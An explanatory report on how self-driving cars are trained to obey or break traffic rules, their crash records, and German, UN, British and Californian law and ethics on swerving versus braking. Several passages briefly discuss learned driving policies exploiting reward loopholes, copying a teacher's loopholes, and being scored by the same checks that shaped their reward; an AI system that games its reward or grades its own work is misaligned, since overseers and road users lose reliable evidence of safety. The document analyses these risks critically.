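The most impressive evidence for training without human examples comes from GIGAFLOW, a simulator described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). A single small neural network controlled all the simulated road users, up to 150 on each map. They earned reward for reaching their destinations and lost it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

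A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

The researchers tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous system on each. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, about as many as Mosaic had with its verifier, although the two counts may not be comparable. The researchers judged that none of the 15 was the policy's fault. On Waymax, which replays scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, they counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

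These benchmarks are a weak test of whether a car obeys traffic law. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, while CARLA penalises them almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

In a separate long simulation, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving. The paper cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. This comparison favours the policy because all the simulated cars ran the same policy and were set to put safety first, whereas real traffic includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements.

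GIGAFLOW also varied the size of each penalty from car to car and gave the network these values as inputs. Some cars therefore learned to drive cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. This variety probably helped the network cope with bad drivers. It also left the finished network able to drive lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the penalty values it receives. When the researchers lowered the value for running red lights, the car became more willing to run them.

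The Tartu researchers used a similar method with networks about a tenth of the size, and their results were much worse. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, their policy stopped first in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. The policy usually let pedestrians go first even though the reward contained no term for giving way to them, which is encouraging, but no regulator would accept a car driving across in front of them in 15% of cases.

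The variety of roads in training matters a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of test scenarios, compared with 3.2% for policies trained on 10,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Self-play may matter less than the amount and variety of experience. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and found that self-play had no consistent advantage.

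Human data may also help with a problem that penalties don't address. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions of nearby road users directly, whereas an end-to-end model has to work from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a policy on this kind of exact data, then uses it to teach a camera-based model. The camera-based model reached the same driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than when it learned from rewards directly. But it learns to obey a red light by copying the teacher, so it also copies any loophole the teacher has found.

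### Fine-tuning on the Highway Code

Instead of penalising a few offences, developers can train a model on the text of a traffic code once someone has translated it into logic. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, did this for parts of the UK Highway Code. Their model takes a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. They turned the code into three checks:

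- **Speed:** The software works out a safe speed for the road layout, the other road users, the weather and the visibility, and applies the lowest.
- **Following distance:** It multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors, for example for a wet road or poor visibility.
- **Priority:** The car must begin to slow down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing.

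The model first learned to copy a programmed driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. In the second stage, it proposed four commands for each image. A separate vision-language model had already listed the relevant facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian about to cross. The software projected each command a short time ahead, checked the result against the rules that applied, and calculated:

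reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared distance from the programmed driver's command

Each rule scores 1 if the command satisfies it and −1 if not. Suppose all three rules apply. A command that copies the programmed driver exactly but breaks one rule gets a reward of 0.33 + 0.03 ≈ 0.37. A command that satisfies all three but differs from the driver's throttle by 0.6 gets 1 + 0.05 − 0.36 = 0.69. Training compares the rewards of the four commands and makes the better ones more likely.

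The reward does not rank the rules, so failing to slow for a pedestrian carries the same penalty as following another car too closely. Any sensible rulebook would rank the pedestrian rule higher.

The researchers tested the model on about 3,600 new images. The table shows the results for the best of three training methods. The rule scores range from −1 (the model always breaks the rule) to 1 (it never breaks the rule).

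| Measure | After copying only | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 19.2% |

The priority score measures whether the model slows down when it should give way. It never did so before the second stage, and always did afterwards. But its overall pass rate was already 92.9% before the second stage, so a developer who looked only at that figure could have put a car on the road that never gave way to pedestrians.

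Following distance barely improved. Dagda and colleagues suggest that it is harder to learn than a speed limit because it depends on what other vehicles do from moment to moment.

They also retrained the model with one rule left out at a time. Without the priority rule, priority violations rose from 0 to 6.1%. They also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule, even though the priority rule was still part of the reward. The rules therefore seem to support one another, perhaps because all three reward slowing down, although the researchers conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

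A more serious limitation is that the study scored the model with the same checks that had determined its reward in training. Both times, the checks relied on the same vision-language model for facts about the scene. If the vision-language model missed a pedestrian, the priority rule did not apply and the test recorded no violation. The test also used recorded images, so the driving model's decisions did not affect what happened next. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in only 4%. Its training did not reward progress, so it might well be too slow in closed-loop simulation, as the car with the neuro-symbolic guard was.

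### Why a trained habit is not a guarantee

On icy roads, the model that had only copied the programmed driver kept to a safe speed in 43.6% of cases. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules. Rule training then raised the figure to 100%.

Human demonstrations have the same problem. Mobileye, whose design competes with Tesla's, points out that people often roll through stop signs, so a system that learns from them may treat this as normal. More data would not help, because if 80% of drivers roll through a certain type of junction, a larger dataset only gives the model a more accurate estimate of that 80%. Developers can delete the rolling stops from the data, but they first need to define a full stop, and that definition is itself an explicit rule.

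More data helps with rare situations, but slowly. A situation that occurs once in a million kilometres appears about ten times in a dataset of 10 million kilometres, and some of the drivers will have handled it badly. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of situations that someone has thought of or that the simulated traffic happens to produce.

Explicit code can contain violations too. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature of its driver-assistance software let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The feature worked only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Engineers had defined the exception with some care, but it was still illegal.

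The recall also shows an advantage of written rules. Tesla could identify the feature and disable it with a software update. If a model has learned from millions of recordings to roll through stop signs, there is no separate feature to disable. The developer has to retrain the model, then test whether it still rolls through stop signs and whether anything else has changed.

Tests can support only a limited claim. Suppose 250 of the Highway Code test images involved the priority rule. If the images were independent, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 1.2% at 95% confidence. Images from the same simulated drive resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. A checker can also fail, but engineers can at least prove what a checker for a simple rule will do with correct inputs.

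Training and checking work best together. Training reduces the number of disagreements with the rules, and developers can use the remaining ones to decide what to train next. Waymo does something similar with its Critic, a separate AI system that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. According to Waymo, without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". In the van example, where the rules conflict, a policy trained with penalties would still put some rules ahead of others, but nobody could read the order of priority from the policy.

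### What the crash records show

Waymo's cars combine a learned driver with a validation layer. Waymo reports that over 271 million driverless miles (about 437 million km) through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. They appear in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Loupia cautions that they depend on the method.

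An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, supports this. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely between cities, at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo presumably uses much the same software in all three cities, so much of the result must depend on the streets and on the human drivers in the comparison.

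Tesla's driverless service has a much shorter record. Tesla began running robotaxis without safety monitors on 22 January 2026, and the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical analyst's newsletter, counts 24 driverless crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, and at least one person needed hospital treatment.

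That is about 12 crashes per million miles, but it would be wrong to compare this with Waymo's 1.28, because the two counts may include different kinds of crash. Many of Tesla's crashes were probably minor. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in its first two months of service. Four happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver on board.

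Injury crashes would be a fairer comparison, but 2 million miles is too short a distance. At the rates implied by Waymo's figures, Waymo's cars would have one or two injury crashes over that distance and human drivers seven or eight, so a few more or fewer crashes could make Tesla's service look excellent or poor. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported that in July Tesla's AI chief cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". By Motorhead's count, Tesla's service had already had several driverless crashes by then, so the claim depends on what "notable" means.

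The crash reports do show one form of outside intervention in Tesla's service, by human operators. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another US robotaxi company, describes such a case. An end-to-end driver that needs a human to drive when it gets stuck still needs a fallback.

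We can't tell from either record what an arbitration layer contributes, because Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than their software architecture. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras, and the two fleets drive in different places. If Waymo's cars crash less, any of these differences could be the reason.

The question can't be settled from Waymo's record alone either, because the validation layer was presumably on the whole time. If the layer prevented half of the injury crashes that the learned driver would otherwise have had, there would have been about 370 without it instead of 185. That is still 64% fewer than for human drivers, so the layer would be a useful extra. If it prevented nine in ten, there would have been about 1,850 without it, 80% more than for human drivers, so the layer would be the main reason the cars are safe.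 The published figures fit both cases equally well. Waymo could narrow the range by publishing how often the layer rejects a trajectory, along with simulations of what would have happened if the car had followed it.

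## What does the law require when safety and a traffic rule pull apart?

Developers cannot rank the rules entirely as they like, because a driverless car needs official approval, its driving can violate traffic law, and its manufacturer may have to defend that driving in court. Most laws on automated driving require both safety and compliance with traffic rules, but don't specify what the car should do when it can't achieve both. Germany's law is more specific than most.

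### Germany puts human life first

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars without a driver in approved operating areas. Under section 1e, such a car must be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. It also needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. It aims to prevent and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it takes account of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
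3. If every option endangers human life, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

Under a separate duty, the car must enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law. In May 2026, *Autonomes Fahren*, by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), listed the same duties.

The second condition settles the easy version of the van example, in which the opposite lane is empty. The car should swerve, because a person's life matters more than a line on the road. An ordinance of 2022, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended, supports this reading. It gives the highest priority to the safety of everyone on and near the road. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else.

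With the oncoming car 150 m away, swerving endangers several people, so the ordinance does not require it. But the ordinance sets no threshold below which a risk stops counting as a danger. A developer could argue that a 1% chance of a head-on collision is too high, or that it is acceptable when the alternative is certain to injure someone.

The ordinance does set a number for situations where a car must give way, such as at a junction. The car has to stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify a smaller margin. If the same margin applied to the swerve, the oncoming car would have to be about 244 to 267 m away when the pedestrian appeared.

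The third condition rules out choosing a victim by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, which are the examples in the explanation of the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The condition does not mention the number of people at risk. The ordinance adds that a car may not put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside it.

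### Does the duty to stop apply to the pedestrian?

The history of the duty to enter a minimal risk condition strongly suggests that it was meant for a purpose other than settling cases like the van example. Read literally, however, it could require the car to stop instead of swerving, because the swerve breaks traffic law.

The Act describes the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This wording comes from a Bundestag committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The government's explanation of the earlier draft adds that the car would normally reach this state by stopping at the next opportunity rather than braking hard. A car with 1.4 s to spare has no time to look for a safe place.

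The government's two examples are also slow situations, one where an obstacle blocks a lane next to a solid line and one where a faulty traffic light stays red. The government expected the car in such cases to have already stopped safely and to be unable to decide by itself whether it may continue. It explicitly excluded brief disturbances while driving, which the car must handle alone.

The pedestrian therefore falls under the duty to avoid accidents, while the duty to stop applies to the broken-down van. If the van blocked the lane and nobody was in danger, the procedure would be as follows:

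1. The car stops behind the van.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as passing the van across the solid line, and sends data about the scene to a person called the technical supervisor.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it only if it does not endanger traffic.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

Under the exception that Manas and colleagues programmed, the car itself decides to cross the line, whereas the German procedure adds human judgement. But too many requests at once could overwhelm the supervisors, as happened to Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco power cut.

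If a supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. In the Austin school bus case, this principle would require the car to check the remote worker's wrong "No" against its own cameras before setting off.

The ordinance requires the supervisor to investigate why a car entered a minimal risk condition before letting it leave. This is sensible after an unexplained collision, but it might not have prevented the Cruise dragging, because the pull-over was arguably a manoeuvre to reach such a condition.

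German law also avoids some conflicts by letting the authorities limit where a car can operate. They can exclude places where it cannot obey the traffic rules, such as level crossings without barriers. This works for permanent features of the road but not for pedestrians, who can step out anywhere.

### Should the law have been more specific?

The German government argued that it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list of them would be incomplete. It preferred to give programmers a framework of general principles based on the work of an ethics commission.

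Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, considers this too timid. He argues that private companies have no right to make life-and-death decisions in advance, so the law must make them. He also points out that the problem is wider than a choice between two certain deaths, because someone must decide what probability of collision makes a manoeuvre unacceptable.

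Without a legal limit on risk, each company decides for itself how much danger a car may impose on an oncoming driver to save a pedestrian. Parliament could set that figure, much like the thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks. The government is right that nobody can list every situation, but engineers could apply the figure on any road without such a list.

### When an emergency excuses a human driver

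Human drivers can often break a traffic rule lawfully in an emergency. Germany's general law on minor offences allows this when it is the only way to avert an immediate danger and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. Crossing a solid line into an empty lane to save a pedestrian easily qualifies. Crossing is much harder to justify if it endangers an oncoming driver, because it risks one life to save another.

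Some traffic rules include exceptions. In Great Britain, a driver may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle or to avoid an accident. A checker that enforced the line without these exceptions would be stricter than the law.

These exceptions are harder to apply to software. A court judges a human driver by what that person knew and could do in the moment, but a developer decides months earlier, with time to consult lawyers and run simulations, and the decision applies to every car in the fleet. The exceptions also apply only if the danger could not have been avoided another way, and the car in the van example could have stopped in time if it had approached at 73 km/h. If a developer's cars regularly pass parked vans too fast, the developer would have trouble arguing that the resulting danger was an emergency.

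### The United Nations asks for a safety case

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) notes that there are two texts. One suits countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

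Both rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also run a safety management system and show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, calls for virtual, track and road tests, then monitoring once the cars are in use.

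The main test is therefore the level of risk a manufacturer can demonstrate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. This lets manufacturers argue that crossing a line can be safer than staying behind it. But a safety case does not itself rank a pedestrian's safety above an oncoming driver's. One manufacturer could argue for braking in the van example and another for swerving, and an assessor might find both arguments reasonable.

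The UN texts govern vehicles, but each country has its own traffic code, so approval of a car does not determine whether crossing a particular road line is an offence.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and legality as separate tests. A self-driving car must drive to an "acceptably safe" standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The second test allows some risk, so a rare infraction does not automatically make a car unfit for approval.

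The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which the government must put before Parliament. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk.

In the van example, a careful driver who took 0.7 s to respond would hit the pedestrian at about 55 km/h. An automated car that braked after 0.3 s would hit the pedestrian at 34 km/h, so it would do better in the comparison. But a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the van. An assessor who looks only at the last two seconds would pass the automated car even if it should have been going more slowly.

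The Act does not rank the rules for an emergency, but a car that correctly uses the exception for crossing a solid line to avoid an accident commits no infraction.

### California can cite the company

For a long time, police in California could not easily ticket a car with no driver. Since July 2026, they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can also restrict where a company's cars may drive, as it did in November 2026 with Waymo's driverless cars on freeways.

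California also has the clearest written safety exception. Its deployment rules, first adopted in 2018, require the company to certify that its cars can comply with traffic law, except when they must break it to make their occupants or other road users safer.

The exception describes how the company must design the car. It does not stop an officer from issuing a notice after a swerve, and the officer may not know that a pedestrian had stepped out. The company would have to show the department its sensor records. The exception also does not cover actions that make one person safer and another less safe, as the swerve does for the pedestrian and the oncoming driver.

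China was also developing national safety requirements for automated driving systems in 2026. Shenzhen's local regulations of 2022 are similar to California's on who is responsible for an offence. If a fully autonomous car breaks traffic law with no driver on board, the police deal with its owner or operator. This rule doesn't specify what the car should do in an emergency.

### What technical standards ask developers to show

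Regulators often rely on technical standards to judge a safety case. Three of them bear directly on a learned driver and its checker.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but the software misreads the scene. Developers look for conditions that trigger such errors, change the design to reduce the danger, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of. Needless emergency braking by a checker also counts as a hazard, so developers cannot dismiss false alarms as merely cautious.

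The German ordinance treats compliance with a 2019 version of this standard as proof that the safety analysis is up to date, although ISO published a full standard in 2022. It also requires tests that can show the car is safer than cars driven by people.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Under it, developers should turn safety goals into requirements for the model, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the model after release. In the van example, a developer might have to show how many scenes in the data contain people stepping out from behind vehicles, and how often the model fails to detect them.

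UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of the whole system. Philip Koopman, the critic of RSS's assumptions, led its development. The standard lists topics the developer must address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. If a developer claims that a checker catches the learned driver's mistakes, the safety case needs evidence to support that claim, including an analysis of what could make both fail together. Waymo's public description of its validation layer would fall well short of that requirement, though the company may have the evidence internally.

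None of the three sets an order of priority. Like IEEE 2846, which requires developers to state their assumptions about other road users, they regulate how a company justifies its choices. A developer could follow all of them and still have to decide whether the car should accept a 3% chance of a head-on collision to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

### Who pays after a crash?

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner or the company running it, is liable without fault, so an injured person does not need to prove that the car made the wrong choice and can claim directly from the insurer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that a defect in the automation generally does not count as an event beyond the keeper's control. The pedestrian could therefore claim compensation whichever rule the car had put first, although stepping into the road might reduce the amount.

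The order of priority matters when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, or when a victim sues the manufacturer directly. The research service calls dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest open challenge for liability law.

German law makes it easier to find out which part of a car's system determined what the car did. The keeper must store data when the car makes an unplanned lane change or evasive manoeuvre, and after accidents and near misses. The data include which safety systems were active and what triggered them. People with a claim after a crash can request the data they need from the keeper, a right the committee recommended. In a car with a learned driver and a checker, the record could show that the checker blocked a swerve planned by the learned driver.

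The EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under them, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

### Can a written priority order protect a manufacturer?

A company can use a written order of priorities to show that it recognised the conflict, consulted experts, tested the alternatives and followed the law. This is particularly useful in Germany, where the manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets the requirements of section 1e. The manufacturer would find it difficult to make that declaration honestly without knowing what the car is designed to prioritise.

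The injured person's lawyer can also see from the same document that the company foresaw the crash and chose its outcome. In the earlier calculation with weighted rules, the car would swerve at a head-on risk of up to about 3.5% if the pedestrian weight was 1, and up to about 21% if it was 5. Suppose the company chose 1, and the car estimated a 10% risk, braked and hit the pedestrian. The pedestrian's lawyer could point out that the car would have swerved if the company had valued pedestrians more highly. If the company had chosen 5 and the car had swerved and hit an oncoming car, the other driver's lawyer could argue the opposite.

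American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, so a company's file of rejected alternatives could be powerful evidence. The company's reasons for its choice also matter. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, partly on evidence that managers had weighed the cost of safety improvements against people's lives. A ranking that trades one person's safety against another's is easier to defend than one that trades safety against profit or shorter journeys.

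A ranking that favours customers is also risky. Kirchmair recalls a Mercedes representative saying that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Under the German ordinance, a manufacturer could not lawfully program that preference where lives are at stake on both sides.

A company gains little protection by writing nothing down and leaving the choice to the learned policy. An expert can run the software through thousands of versions of the crash and work out what it prioritises. The company would then have to defend the same choice without any record of its reasons. In Britain, withholding safety information from the regulator can also be a crime.

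A manufacturer's best protection from liability would be a priority order set by law. Under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. A company whose car crossed a solid line into an empty lane could at least cite Germany's rule that human life comes first, but it would have no such rule to cite for choosing between a pedestrian and an oncoming driver.

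## Why is there no agreed ethical solution?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided saying when a car may endanger an oncoming driver to save a pedestrian, partly because people disagree about the answer. The disagreement has several sources, including uncertainty about what the public wants and about which moral theory is right. Better surveys could reduce the first uncertainty but not the second.

### What people already agree on

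In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. This Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, which the German statute later drew on.

Rule 7, which few people dispute, puts human life ahead of property and animals. The experts knew this could go wrong, for instance if a car avoided a person by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. They kept the rule because it should prevent the most harm in most cases and engineers can implement it.

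There is also little dispute that the car in the van example should cross the line when the opposite lane is empty.

The Commission also wants cars to drive defensively enough that dilemmas do not arise. The principle is easy to accept, but people disagree about how much slower traffic may become for the sake of safety.

### Moral theories applied to the swerve

People no longer agree on what the self-driving car should do when the oncoming car is 150 m away. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pedestrian hit at 34 km/h has a 30% chance of serious injury, that each person in a head-on collision has a 90% chance, and that swerving leads to a head-on collision with probability p.

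Harm minimisation, which utilitarians favour, adds up the expected injuries. With one person in each car, braking causes 0.3 serious injuries on average and swerving causes 1.8p, so the car should swerve if p is below 17%. The appeal of this approach is that it counts everyone's injuries equally, whichever vehicle they are in. People who do not know whether they will be the pedestrian or the driver also have a good reason to want the fewest injuries overall. But the answer depends on facts the car may not have, such as how many people are in the oncoming car. If there are four, the limit falls to 7%.

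Under a theory of duties and rights, the oncoming driver, who is obeying the law, has a right not to be endangered to resolve someone else's emergency. This lets drivers who follow the rules rely on automated cars never to swerve at them deliberately.

However, rights are harder to apply than they look. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) discusses two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Most people think that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer away from five workers towards one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. Foot argues that the driver kills someone either way, while the surgeon would be killing one person rather than letting five die. The car in the van example resembles the trolley because it may hit someone whatever it does, so the difference between killing and letting die does not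 settle what it should do. People also cannot have a right against all added risk, since ordinary overtaking would violate it.

Contractualists look for the rule that each affected person could reasonably accept, and they compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. A version inspired by the philosopher John Rawls protects whoever is worst off. Keeling describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that picks the action with the highest minimum chance of survival. If we apply the same idea to serious injury, we compare the pedestrian's 30% risk with a risk of 0.9p for each person in the cars, so the self-driving car should swerve if p is below 33%. Under this approach, nobody has to accept a large risk so that many others can each avoid a small one. The drawback is that it ignores how many people are at risk, so the car would expose 50 bus passengers to a 25% risk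 each to spare one pedestrian a 30% risk.

A fourth approach is to judge whether the risk is fair, given who created it. Cars bring far more danger to the road than pedestrians do. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on translating traffic rules into logic, describes the driver's duty of care towards pedestrians as asymmetrical, because the driver has to anticipate other people's mistakes. These considerations favour swerving, but the fact that this pedestrian stepped out in front of a car favours braking.

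The table gives the highest head-on risk at which the car would still swerve.

| Approach | One person in each car | Four people in the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 17% | 7% |
| Same, but the pedestrian counts double for being unprotected | 33% | 13% |
| Same, but the pedestrian counts half for being at fault | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | 33% | 33% |
| Never endanger an uninvolved person | About 0 | About 0 |

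Better sensors would give the car a more accurate value of p, but they could not tell the developer which row to use.

### Approving of a car but not wanting to buy it

Public opinion does not easily settle the question. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 US residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

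People were much less keen to own a car that minimised casualties. In the third survey, they imagined riding with another person, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties.

Self-sacrificing cars pose a social dilemma because each buyer would like everyone else to own one but would rather not own one themselves. Few would sell if buyers could choose a car that protected its passengers instead. Regulation is the usual remedy, but respondents surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues opposed it. Their median rating for buying a car was 21 if the government required it to be self-sacrificing, compared with 59 for an unregulated car.

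They warn that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose automated cars would save 1,000 lives a year, and a self-sacrifice rule would save another 10 a year. Over ten years, the rule would save 100 lives, but delaying the cars by just over five weeks would cancel that out.

The argument is sound, but the survey evidence for it is weak. In 2015, respondents were paid 25 cents each to rate imaginary cars, and the researchers did not expect attitudes to stay fixed. Robotaxi passengers also do not buy the car, and few will ask what it would do in an unavoidable crash. The dilemma could return if a company advertised that its cars always put the passenger first.

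### Forty million answers to the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered opinions on a much larger scale. Its website showed users an automated car about to crash and two possible outcomes. One group would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Users chose the outcome they preferred in each of 13 dilemmas per session.

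The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly people
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- swerving or staying on course

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely users were to spare one type of character than the other, averaged over the other factors. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so users spared the young over the elderly in roughly three out of four choices. Users also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status were weaker but still clear.

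The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

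These differences are mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and sorting them by sex, age, education, income, politics or religion did not produce groups with opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues conclude that the disagreements are substantial but may not rule out a shared set of principles.

That is a fair reading, but developers can learn less from the experiment than its size suggests. The users chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. The dilemmas also treated every death as certain, so the results don't show whether a 3% risk of a head-on collision is acceptable, which is what a developer needs to know in the van example.

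### When popular preferences conflict with equal treatment

Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving and the German statute both forbid distinctions by age and other personal features. This conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, which is to spare the young. Awad and colleagues do not argue that governments should follow that preference, but they expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

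A reasonable argument for favouring the young is that everyone is young once, so a rule that protects children more gives each person the same protection over a whole life. But the car would have to judge ages correctly in a fraction of a second.

Popularity is also a poor reason for such a rule, because the same users preferred to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. A government that followed the majority on age but not on status would need another principle to explain the difference, and that principle, rather than the survey, would justify the rule.

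Developers can protect children without ranking lives, because the rule can depend on how children move. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so the car should slow down more for a child.

### Combining opinions needs a procedure

Suppose three groups of equal size each rank three rules for the swerve: causing the least total harm, protecting the worst-off person, and never endangering anyone uninvolved. The first group ranks them in that order. The second puts protecting the worst-off first, then never endangering the uninvolved, then least total harm. The third puts never endangering the uninvolved first, then least total harm, then protecting the worst-off.

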